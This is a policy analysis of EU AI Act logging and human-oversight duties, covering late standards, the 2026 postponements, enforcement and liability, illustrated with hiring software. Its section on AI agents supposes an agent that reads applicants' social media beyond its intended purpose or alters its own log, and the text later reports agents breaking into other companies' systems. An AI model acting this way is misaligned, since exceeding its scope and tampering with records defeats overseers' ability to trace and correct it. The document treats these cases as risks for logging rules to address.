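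The July 2026 amendments added a paragraph to Article 40(2) that requires the Commission to request standards or similar documents to facilitate compliance and a "presumption of conformity" with both Section 2 and Section 3. Legislators apparently wanted standards to have a wider effect, but Article 40(1), which grants the presumption, is unchanged in the text on EUR-Lex.

The new paragraph is more naturally read as only telling the Commission what to order. Article 40(1) also refers to high-risk systems that conform to standards, which is a poor fit for an employer's duty to train its recruiters. A court could still read the paragraph as extending the presumption, since it would otherwise have little effect on Section 3, but providers and employers would be unwise to rely on that reading. The same doubt affects the planned standard on quality management, because the quality management duty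 is also in Section 3. Common specifications would not solve the problem, because Article 41 limits them to Section 2 for high-risk systems.

The lack of a standard has only modest consequences for log-keeping. Anyone can check whether a provider kept a log for six months, and the only open question is whether the provider should have kept it longer. The lack matters more for the employer, which has to show that its recruiters had enough competence, training and authority, with no standard to settle what counts as enough.

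The Commission must issue guidelines on applying the Act, which may help. Since the 2026 amendments, the required topics explicitly include the deployer's duties in Article 26, but the provision does not mention Article 19.

### Access, incidents and fines

When a competent authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must give it access to the logs that the provider controls. Employers have no equally specific duty, but they must cooperate with the authorities. Market surveillance authorities can also see the provider's documentation and the data it used to train and test the system. They can demand the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

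Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating the applicant's complaint, can request information through the market surveillance authority. The 2026 amendments expressly extended their access from "documentation" to "information", which makes it easier to argue that logs are included. If the documents do not settle the matter, the body can ask the authority to have the software tested.

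The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order the firms it supervises to keep all the data it needs, which could stop them from deleting logs after six months.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, and these can include breaches of EU law on fundamental rights. They must do so as soon as they establish a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the type of incident:

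- two days after becoming aware of a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days after becoming aware of an incident in which someone died;
- 15 days after becoming aware of other serious incidents.

If the provider learned on 1 June that its software had unlawfully downgraded applicants over 55, Article 73 would require it to report this by 16 June. The provider would also have to investigate, and to inform the authorities before altering the software in a way that might affect a later inquiry. Article 73 does not expressly extend the retention period for logs, but deleting them during an investigation would be hard to reconcile with the duty to cooperate.

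Providers that breach their duties on logging, oversight and log-keeping, and deployers that breach Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the lower of the two amounts applies. A small provider with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000, while a large employer with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €60 million.

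Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The list of fines does not include the duty to give access to logs. But a provider that refused access might be unable to demonstrate on request that its system complies, which can lead to the higher fine.

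## Late AI standards and postponed dates, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act lets the provider of the ranking software decide what its log contains, and a standard was supposed to guide that decision. CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines for that standard. When Parliament and the Council postponed the duties in July 2026, the logging standard had only just reached public enquiry.

### Two missed deadlines

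In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026. That request was based on the proposed law, so the Commission issued a new version in June 2025 to match the final Act. The new version moved the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates.

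Neither deadline was realistic for logging. The European logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, was due for submission to public enquiry on 12 February 2025, according to its catalogue entry. A 12-week enquiry from that date, like the one on the quality management standard, would have ended in May 2025, after the first deadline. CEN did not open the enquiry until 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late.

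The drafts also had problems of substance that a few days of editing could not fix. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

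In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, to save time. The quality management standard, EN 18286, had a vote anyway. According to the catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the vote closed on 11 June 2026, almost five months after the enquiry ended. Part of that time was presumably spent revising the text, so skipping the vote would save the logging draft less than five months.

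The Commission also plans to check AI standards using its own staff and the JRC instead of the outside consultants who assess medical standards. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they can point out legal problems but cannot vote. This could shorten the final assessment, because the people who decide on citation will already know the drafts.

### New dates, six days before the old one

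The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The Commission first proposed to make the dates depend on when the standards were ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission would have determined when standards and other compliance tools were available, and the duties would have applied within six or 12 months of that decision. Parliament and the Council rejected this and set fixed dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

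| Systems | Original date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as the ranking software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I, such as AI safety parts in lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Parliament adopted its position on the postponement on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text on 29 June, according to the regulation's footnotes. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the first of the original dates. Until then, a careful provider had to prepare for August 2026 while expecting not to have to comply.

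Recital 40, in the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, gives two reasons for the postponement. Standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would endanger effective application and could raise costs significantly, by more than the date justified. They also warned that firms and authorities in different countries might interpret the rules differently without the standards, specifications and guidance. The recital does not estimate how much another 16 months without the duties would harm people affected by high-risk systems, such as rejected applicants. The Commission also left out the harm from delay when it postponed the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment.

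The first proposal was meant to give firms time to use the tools before the duties applied, but it would have been hard to operate. The Commission would have had to decide whether the tools were "available" when, for example, the quality management standard was finished but the logging standard was not. Firms with experts on the standards committees would also have had some influence over when their own duties began.

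Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they let an authority hire inspectors for a known starting date. They make a standards gap less likely, but I would not call them a solution to it. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but recitals are not binding, and the dates stay the same if the measures are late.

### Guidance promised for 2027

The 2026 amendments promise several documents that could help before or alongside a standard.

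| Document | Due | Possible use for logging |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law, for Annex I systems | 1 August 2027 | Helps a lift manufacturer fit AI risks into its existing risk and quality management |
| Guidance on the plan for monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template | 2 September 2027 | May indicate which data a provider should collect |
| Simplified form for technical documentation, for smaller firms | No date in the provision | Gives a small provider a format for explaining its choice of events |

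The monitoring guidance is the most relevant of these, because one of a log's three purposes is to help the provider monitor its system. If the template includes a question about how often users overrule the system, the provider of the ranking software will have a good reason to log overruled rankings. It would have three months to add them. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template, but legislators removed that power in 2026, partly to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

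A provider must also know whether its system is high-risk, because Article 12 applies only to high-risk systems. The Commission published draft guidelines on this question and accepted feedback until 23 June 2026, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions. The ranking software is an easy case because Annex III covers systems that sort job applications. Software that only finds a free slot for an interview is less clear. A court can disagree with the final guidelines, so Tech Jacks Solutions goes too far in calling them the operative reference for all Annex III assessments.

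In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission mentioned guidance as a way to fill gaps left by late standards. It was not planning common specifications "at this stage" but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Specifications begun then would probably come too late for December 2027, given how long the medical ones took. Guidance is therefore the more likely substitute if the logging standard is late.

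### What the European draft requires

The European logging draft, prEN 18229-1, defines an event broadly, as a change of state or circumstances. CEN adds that an event can also be an expected change that does not happen. For the ranking software, this could include a recruiter never opening an application. The sparse log described earlier would miss this, as would a log that records only what users do.

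The examples that follow are less helpful for recruitment. They include changes in temperature readings, processor use, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. A factory engineer would recognise most of them, but a provider of recruitment software has to work out its own equivalents.

A provider first decides how much traceability its system needs, based on the system's intended purpose and the kind of harm it could cause. The draft contains a table of questions about that harm, each linked to additional requirements. The first question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must ensure that logs are kept until the harm can be identified and attributed.

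This could change the outcome for the applicant rejected on 1 March 2028, whose log entry the employer could delete after six months. She could argue that losing the job is irreversible because someone else now has it. The provider might answer that she can apply for other jobs. If the provider accepts that argument about irreversibility when it designs the log, six months is too short, because applicants often learn of possible discrimination much later. The draft's definition of harm partly supports her argument because it includes economic interference with fundamental rights, even if the person is unaware of it.

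The definition of traceability is less favourable to her. CEN links it to Article 12 and explains it as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be enough for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider could argue that it can show both by logging the software version and the type of vacancy, without recording any applicant's rank. The draft's other requirements may still call for individual records, but this definition leaves open whether a sparse log is enough or a rich one is required.

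The rest of the draft is organised around the purposes in Article 12. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the contents list of the German edition, shows separate clauses on events that:

- help analyse hazardous situations;
- indicate a possible substantial modification;
- support monitoring after sale;
- help the deployer monitor the system.

The AI draft also has a table summarising the events to log. The radio equipment standard, EN 18031, has no such table among its binding requirements, so the AI draft may give an inspector more to check. But CEN's introduction describes these clauses as requirements for how to determine exactly which events to log, so two providers could still draw up different lists.

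Another clause requires the provider to continually reassess which events to log. This is useful for the ranking software, whose provider may discover only after a year that recruiters overrule it mainly for older applicants. It also makes enforcement harder, since an inspector has to establish which events the provider should have been logging at the time.

The draft has a clause on protecting logs, which the AI Act barely covers. Whether the clause would stop the provider or the employer from editing log entries depends on its details.

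For remote biometric identification, the draft follows the fixed list in Article 12 and distinguishes searching for one known person in a database from comparing a stream of passers-by with a watch list. It also defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. If a station camera ran for 30 days without a pause, its log would show one start and one end. An investigator would need the time of each match to learn anything from it.

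### The international standard beneath it

Providers who follow the European logging draft must also follow parts of three other documents: the quality management standard, the risk management draft prEN 18228, and ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging. Smith writes that ISO and IEC supply the technical specification for logging, and that CEN adds the link to EU law that a presumption of conformity requires.

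CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier public draft of the international text, groups the triggers for a log entry under three headings. The last column shows how they apply to the ranking software.

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes | The software cannot read an applicant's CV |
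| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs outside the intended domain, model drift | Scores for older applicants fall after an update |
| Human oversight | Interventions by people | A recruiter overrules a ranking |

The third heading makes it easier to argue that overruled rankings are relevant, and the draft includes "user override event" as an example of an event type. But under the draft, providers are to select events according to risk, so the heading alone does not oblige every provider to log every override.

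The draft requires the technical file to explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those to log, as well as any limits imposed by privacy or storage. This requirement is probably the draft's most useful contribution to enforcement. An inspector who disagrees with a sparse log can start with the provider's written reasons and ask, for instance, why totals are enough to detect discrimination.

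VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists error messages, their severity and the steps taken to recover as information to log, which can also include user IDs where privacy permits. It also describes rules on who may read, write or delete logs. Such logs help diagnose a crash, but they help less with a ranking that ran without error and was still discriminatory.

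The 2025 draft also recommends timestamps rather than requiring them. It states that log entries "should be timestamped", and standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. The JRC had listed timestamps among the minimum contents of a log. The drafters may have changed this in the final draft, which went out in spring 2026, or the European standard may be stricter.

The Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, as a substitute for European work. It found that the standard uses a different concept of risk from the AI Act and could not support the Act's quality management duty. This objection applies less to ISO/IEC 24970, because the European draft adds its own definitions of harm, which cover health and fundamental rights. It would matter more for a provider that followed only the international text.

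### AI agents that take many steps

Both logging drafts have to work for AI agents, which take many steps on their own to carry out a task. An agent ranking 400 job applicants might take 12 steps for each one, including reading the CV, looking up a qualification, using another model to summarise a work sample and calculating a score. If each step is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, the agent will get at least one step wrong for about 45 applicants, and an investigator who sees only the final ranks cannot tell which ones.

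The international draft lists handoffs between AI systems, communication between a system and its components, and the use of external data as possible sources of log entries. It also requires the provider to make related events traceable to one another, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider that thinks its agent poses little risk could record the score and omit the 11 steps before it.

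The European definition of traceability works better for agents than for simple rankings. Suppose an agent assessing applicants starts reading their social media, which its provider never intended. A log that shows whether the system stayed within its intended purpose would have to include those searches. Recording them takes less storage than keeping everything the agent read, and would show an investigator where to look.

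If an AI agent depends on another company's model, the agent's provider cannot log what happens inside that model. The AI Act requires the provider and its supplier to specify the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement, with an exception for some free and open-source components. The provider should use this agreement to obtain notice of model updates and records of failed requests.

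An agent with broad access to a server might also be able to alter its own log. The international draft allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system. Either is reasonable for a simple ranking program, but if an agent can edit files, it is much safer to keep the log in a separate system that the agent cannot write to freely. A standard could reasonably require this.

The drafts can accommodate agents but leave the provider to decide which steps matter. According to the international draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is a good reason to review the list of logged steps often. It also supports logging more steps in the first months and fewer once the provider knows where the agent fails.

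### Human oversight has no finished standard

The Commission's order covers Articles 10 to 15 of the AI Act, so CEN and CENELEC must also write standards for human oversight under Article 14. The logging draft has chapters on record-keeping and documentation but none on how people should supervise a system. According to the European Parliament, only the quality management standard had come out as of October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

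A cited logging standard would therefore give the provider no presumption of conformity for oversight. The standard could help an employer find out how often recruiters overrule the software, but not whether the screen explains the scores well enough for recruiters to notice a mistake.

An oversight standard will probably be harder to write. The Commission intends to assess AI standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and two of its criteria are awkward here:

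- Tests should be reproducible. If 50 applications are deliberately misplaced, one group of recruiters might correct 40 and another 25, using the same software.
- Requirements should concern the product and its design, not a firm's competence or resources. A standard could require a button for overruling a ranking, but would have difficulty requiring the employer to train the person who uses it.

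The second criterion also conflicts with legislators' 2026 instruction to the Commission to request standards that help with the duties of providers and deployers as well. The Commission may have to relax the criterion or cover training in guidance. Until then, an employer has only the general wording of Article 26.

### When could the Commission cite the logging standards?

In mid-2026, CEN's catalogue listed the European logging standard for publication on 30 May 2027. An older entry for the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, gave 14 June 2027, but it predates the final draft, so that standard may be ready sooner.

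The European date looks plausible. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, and the standard came out in October 2026, a little under a year later. At the same pace, the logging standard would come out in the first half of May 2027. Skipping the formal vote could save more time, but difficult comments from the enquiry could cancel that saving.

Citation is harder to predict. EN 18286 was listed for publication on 4 August 2026. The European Parliament's timeline describes it as "published" in October, about two and a half months later, and links to the standards bodies' own catalogue. "Published" could mean cited in the Official Journal or only published by CEN and CENELEC. If it means the latter, the delay shows how late a standard can be published, but not how quickly the Commission cites one.

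The other precedent is EN 18031, which the Commission cited about five months after publication. The table applies both intervals to the logging standards.

| Assumption | European standard | ISO/IEC 24970 | Compared with 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation two and a half months after the listed date | Mid-August 2027 | End of August 2027 | More than three months before |
| Citation five months after the listed date | End of October 2027 | Mid-November 2027 | Between two and five weeks before |
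| Publication slips by two and a half months, then citation takes five | Mid-January 2028 | End of January 2028 | Six to eight weeks after |

If the bodies publish on time, citation falls between mid-August and mid-November 2027, so the ranking software would probably have a cited standard when the duty begins. I am not very confident in this, because it rests on two precedents and a short delay would create a gap. For Annex I systems, even the slowest case leaves about six months before August 2028.

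Once CEN publishes the standard, the provider can compare its log with the requirements and change the log without waiting for the Commission to cite the standard. If publication is on time, the provider would have about six months to do this before December 2027. The Commission could still refuse the standard or cite it with restrictions, as it did for radio equipment, and the provider might then have to change the log again.

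The Commission could object to the logging draft on several points. The Commission's checklist discourages standards from interpreting the law, but the draft explains what traceability means "in the context of Article 12". The checklist also calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, but under the draft each provider determines its own level of traceability. The draft also contains minor mistakes, such as the wrong draft number (18226-1) in the page headers. Similar mistakes helped to delay many construction standards.

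The risk management draft could cause a longer delay. The logging draft takes its definitions of harm and hazardous situation from it. In May 2026 CEN still labelled the risk management text an ordinary draft, whereas the quality management and international logging texts were final drafts. If the risk management standard is late, the Commission would have to decide whether to cite a logging standard that depends on an unfinished document. The officials who reviewed the drafts in 2025 had already criticised how they fitted together.

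The dispute with ISO and IEC over free access is another uncertainty. If the two bodies delay offering ISO/IEC 24970 for citation, the European standard may be ready before one of the documents it depends on.

### Who writes the standards, and who may watch

The logging standard may determine whether a rejected applicant can trace her ranking, so it matters who helps write it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, counted 143 members of JTC 21. According to Euronews, 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

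The Commission disputes this. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two figures could both be right, because the campaigners counted members, while the questionnaire relied on experts' own answers. A self-employed consultant might count as a consultancy in one and as an independent in the other.

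Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the membership list on the committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information that is not in the official minutes are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Working documents are also normally confidential.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, committee minutes and working documents, and to introduce rules on balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, according to a letter from the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026). It made three main arguments:

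1. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own procedures, and the Commission does not hold the information on affiliations.
2. The 2024 ruling on free access covers standards only after citation, because a draft has no legal effect. Releasing drafts and minutes would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.
3. Conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committees need.

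The third argument is strong against banning industry experts, but not against naming their employers. If the minutes named them, readers could see, for example, whether firms that sell recruitment software had opposed logging individual rankings. The second argument may be legally correct, but under it the public gains a right to read the text only once the text has become difficult to change. The public enquiry partly compensates, since anyone can comment on a draft, but it does not reveal who argued for which wording or what the committee rejected beforehand.

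Representation also depends on money and time. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for standardisation work and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million. Both take part in JTC 21, and ETUC leads the committee's group on inclusiveness. But the same grants have to cover many other subjects, and the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make participation difficult.

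On 25 November 2026 Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho also noted the Commission's efforts to involve civil society, but stressed that transparency is important for measures that play a key role in applying EU law and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more of it.

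The decision came six months after the enquiry on the logging draft opened. If the enquiry lasted 12 weeks, it closed in August, so any new openness would mainly affect how the committee handles the comments. Publishing the comments with the committee's answers would let an equality body see whether anyone had asked for individual rankings in the log, and why the drafters agreed or refused.

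## How AI logging duties are likely to be enforced

Seven earlier cases offer some guidance on how authorities will enforce the AI Act's logging duties.

| Regime | Length of the gap | What filled it | Who judged conformity | What enforcement followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction products, from 1991 | About nine years until the first standard | Differing national rules | National authorities and designated bodies | A court case against Germany's extra requirements; the Commission later admitted that market surveillance had underperformed |
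| Protective equipment, from 1992 | Up to three years, longer for some items | National rules | Notified bodies, except for the simplest items | No figures |
| High-risk blood tests, from 2002 | None | Commission specifications with fixed numbers | Notified bodies | No figures |
| Machine controls, from 2009 | None in law, but many builders were not ready | Two more years for the old standard | Mostly the manufacturer | No reported inspections or withdrawals |
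| Medical devices, from 2021 | Seven weeks until the first citations; over three quarters of the requested standards still uncited after five years | Uncited standards, guidance, extended certificates | Notified bodies, except for the simplest devices | Leniency towards expired certificates |
| Car crash recorders, from 2022 | None | A UN list of data and tests | National approval authorities | Production checks, normally every two years |
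| Radio equipment cybersecurity, from 2025 | None for most products; still open for some payment devices | A one-year postponement, then citation with restrictions | The manufacturer, or a notified body where no cited standard applied | Advice first in Northern Ireland; no published results on cybersecurity |

These cases are fairly good evidence of how legislators, the Commission and firms behave when standards are late. But none of them produced a count of the products that broke a requirement that had no standard, so they don't reliably show how many breaches authorities catch.

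### Does the analogy hold?

A prediction for AI based on these cases needs four premises:

1. When standards are late, EU institutions relax the law to keep products on the market.
2. Firms without a cited standard adopt the nearest technical document.
3. Authorities begin with advice and with faults that are easy to prove.
4. AI logging is similar enough for the same things to happen.

EU institutions relaxed the law in most of the cases, usually because products would otherwise have disappeared from the market. That motive is weaker for AI, because most providers assess their own systems and can sell them without a standard. EU institutions also do not always delay requirements when a standard is late. In April 2026, the Commission saw no need to postpone the machinery requirements on software tampering, although the standard for them was unfinished.

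Medical device makers adopted a common risk management standard before the Commission cited it, but they knew that a notified body would question anything unusual. Few AI providers will face such a reviewer. A gap in harmonised standards would therefore lead more to differences between logs that nobody compares than to a queue for review. Suppose providers sell 1,000 types of high-risk system in a country, and the authority inspects 20 a year at random. Each type has a 2% chance of inspection in a given year, or about 6% over three years.

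Customers could do some of the checking by asking, when they buy, that products conform to the published standard. But employers have little reason to demand detailed logs that job applicants could later use against them.

The evidence that authorities start with easy faults is weak, because missing CE markings may dominate their statistics only because they are easy to count. However, some of the same agencies will enforce the AI Act, and they will probably carry over some of their working methods. Bundesnetzagentur, which supervises radio equipment in Germany, has a central role there under a law in force since 29 July, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). In the Netherlands, draft legislation would give a coordinating role to RDI, the inspectorate that promised to monitor radio equipment actively.

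### Where AI logging differs

The fourth premise, similarity, is the weakest. An authority can test a helmet years after its manufacture, but it cannot recover an event that software never recorded. Suppose the ranking software processes 2,000 applications a day, and an authority discovers after nine months that the software does not log overruled rankings. The provider could fix this with an update within days, but the recruiters' decisions on about 540,000 applications would still be missing. If the provider had kept the old version and the data, it could recreate the rankings, but not what the recruiters did with them.

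Harm to rights is also harder to notice than an injury. An applicant who never gets an interview usually cannot tell whether age was the reason. Even an investigator with good records needs many of them to detect discrimination. Suppose employers using the software invite 5% of younger applicants and 4% of equally qualified older ones. An investigator would need about 6,700 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. One vacancy with 400 applicants is far too small a sample, so the investigator would have to combine logs from many vacancies and know the applicants' ages.

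An inspector can get most of the evidence about a helmet or a baby monitor from the product and the manufacturer's file, but deployers hold much of the evidence about an AI system. If 200 employers use the same software to rank job applicants, there are 200 sets of hiring decisions, often in different personnel systems. The European Union's July 2026 amendments help a little by expressly allowing the market surveillance authority to request information from the deployer as well as the provider when an equality body asks for it.

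The precedents are a reasonable guide to what the Commission and legislators will do before December 2027. But they probably make later enforcement look easier than it will be, because most of the earlier regimes had an outside reviewer or a physical product to test.

### Would a short gap matter?

A gap of a few weeks or months may well do little harm. If CEN publishes the logging standard on time, providers can follow it from about June 2027 without waiting for citation. Citation changes who has to prove conformity but not what the software records. Authorities are also unlikely to inspect many systems in the first few months.

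The five-year gap for spectacle frames somewhat supports this view, because it seems to have caused little trouble. But frame makers had a familiar standard to follow, and nobody has comparable experience with logs designed to protect job applicants.

A longer gap would be more serious, particularly if the standard came out late, because providers would then design their first logs from the wording of Article 12 alone. A provider that had already sold a system with sparse logs to 200 employers would have a commercial reason to defend those logs. On balance, a gap of weeks matters much less than the exemption for older systems, which could leave some of those systems without a logging duty indefinitely.

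### Systems already on the market

The amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before the duties apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off is 2 December 2027 for the ranking software and 2 August 2028 for AI safety parts in products such as lifts.

The exemption applies to a type and model, so under recital 39 of the amendments, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling the same design. For example, a provider that sells its first copy to an employer on 1 December 2027 can sell the unchanged software to other employers in 2029 without the log that Article 12 requires.

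The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers, so the employers who buy the software in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26 to assign competent overseers or keep logs. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply to them, as do equality and data protection law.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, 32 months after the duty starts for Annex III systems. A town council that ranks applicants with an exempt system must therefore comply by then, but a supermarket using one may never have to. The rules for older medical devices were stricter, because their makers had to apply to a notified body and meet a final deadline.

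Recital 39 gives no estimate of how many systems will qualify. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 exempt types at different rates of redesign or withdrawal.

| Share redesigned or withdrawn each year | Still exempt after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 729 | 590 |
| 30% | 700 | 343 | 168 |
| 60% | 400 | 64 | 10 |

Many firms already keep records to find faults or bill customers, so the number of types without logs may be lower than the number of exempt types. But a single type may have hundreds of users, and the 16-month postponement gave providers more time to put exempt types on the market.

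AI products change quickly, which may make the highest rate the most realistic, but much depends on what counts as a significant change in design, which the amended article does not define. Replacing the model that calculates the scores would probably count and changing the colour of a button would not, but a monthly update that slightly alters how the software weighs work experience is harder to classify. The Act's related concept of a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned for in its original conformity assessment, and an exempt system may never have had that assessment.

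Because of this uncertainty, a firm that knows its software treats older applicants unfairly might hesitate to redesign it, since the redesign could bring in the logging duty and all the other requirements. An inspector has to establish when the provider first sold the type and whether its design has changed since, much as German inspectors must find out when a baby monitor cleared customs. A provider that wants to rely on the exemption should keep a dated record of its versions.

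The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Without it, employers might have to stop using software they had bought lawfully, and small providers might withdraw products rather than rebuild them. A final date for private users, like the one for public authorities, could have given them time without leaving the exemption open-ended.

### How ready are the authorities?

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). In March 2026, the European Commission's list named contact points in only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). An April copy of the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed three of the eight as still awaiting a final national decision.

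The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, counted nine countries that by 17 June had designated both a market surveillance authority and an authority to approve and monitor notified bodies, as the Act requires. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated no authority. Germany's law took effect in July, so at least ten countries now have a legal framework.

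Designating an authority does not guarantee that it is working. The Institute lists Denmark as ready because a Danish law named three authorities in 2025. In August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* reported that Denmark had no national supervisor and that people had no way to complain. The Institute is probably right about the law, since it cites the act by number. The newspaper may have meant that the complaint system was not running, which matters more to a rejected applicant than whether the law names an authority.

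Countries have also chosen very different structures. Cyprus has one authority for everything, while Ireland has 15 for market surveillance alone. The law firm CMS warns of fragmentation in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. That count presumably includes many existing product authorities, because it is otherwise hard to reconcile with six countries having designated none. Specialised authorities know their own products well, but an employer with offices in several countries may meet inspectors who disagree about which events are relevant.

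According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, the Act requires countries to give their authorities adequate resources and knowledgeable staff, and to review those resources every year. Neither the Institute's overview nor the Commission's list gives staff numbers or budgets for national authorities, or mentions guidance for inspectors on judging a log. Member states shared experience of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate, on 18 November 2026, and the next meeting is due in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

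The amended provision on the Commission's guidelines sets no date for those on logging and oversight. The Commission is further ahead with its template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete from December 2027. According to Uuk, comments on the draft template are open until 15 January 2027. These deployers must send their assessment results to the market surveillance authority, so inspectors will at least learn where some high-risk systems are in use.

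### The AI Office's priorities

The AI Office supervises hiring software only in certain cases, mainly when the provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its best-known team, which works on the most advanced models, had 36 staff when the Office gained new powers in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The New York Times estimated the number at about 40 in September and found that staff and budget limits had hampered enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

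The Commission first used its new powers on 1 September, when it asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. These priorities are understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and they suggest that logs of job applications will not be a high priority for the Office in 2027.

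When the AI Office is responsible, it has stronger powers than many national authorities. It can fine a firm for breaching any applicable provision, including those missing from the Act's general list of fines, such as the duty to give authorities access to logs. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a firm answers a formal request. A firm with an annual turnover of €730 million, or €2 million a day, could face up to €100,000 for each day of delay. The Commission has drafted detailed procedures for such cases, and the Future of Life Institute responded with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

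The minimum period for keeping a log could end by the time the AI Office decides whether to act on a complaint. When a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office has up to four months to reply. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on 1 March 2028, and the authority refers her complaint on 1 May. The Office could reply as late as 1 September, the day the minimum period ends. So the authority should ask the employer and the provider to preserve the log as soon as the complaint arrives.

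Complaints are likely to start many cases, because authorities cannot inspect every system. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority. The AI Office has also opened online tools for complaints and whistleblowing, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who knows that the provider switched off logging could help the Office more than many routine inspections would.

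### Poor logs in court

A firm may have to pay damages in court over a poor log before a regulator contacts it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

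Suppose a lift first sold in September 2028 uses an AI system to check whether the doorway is clear, and its doors close on a passenger and break her arm. Her claim could proceed as follows:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as medical records and a witness statement.
2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, which could include the log. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
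3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the lift was defective.
4. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the lift broke mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk of such an injury.
5. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. A good log would help, for example by showing that the sensor detected the passenger and that the doors closed because of a power fault in the building.

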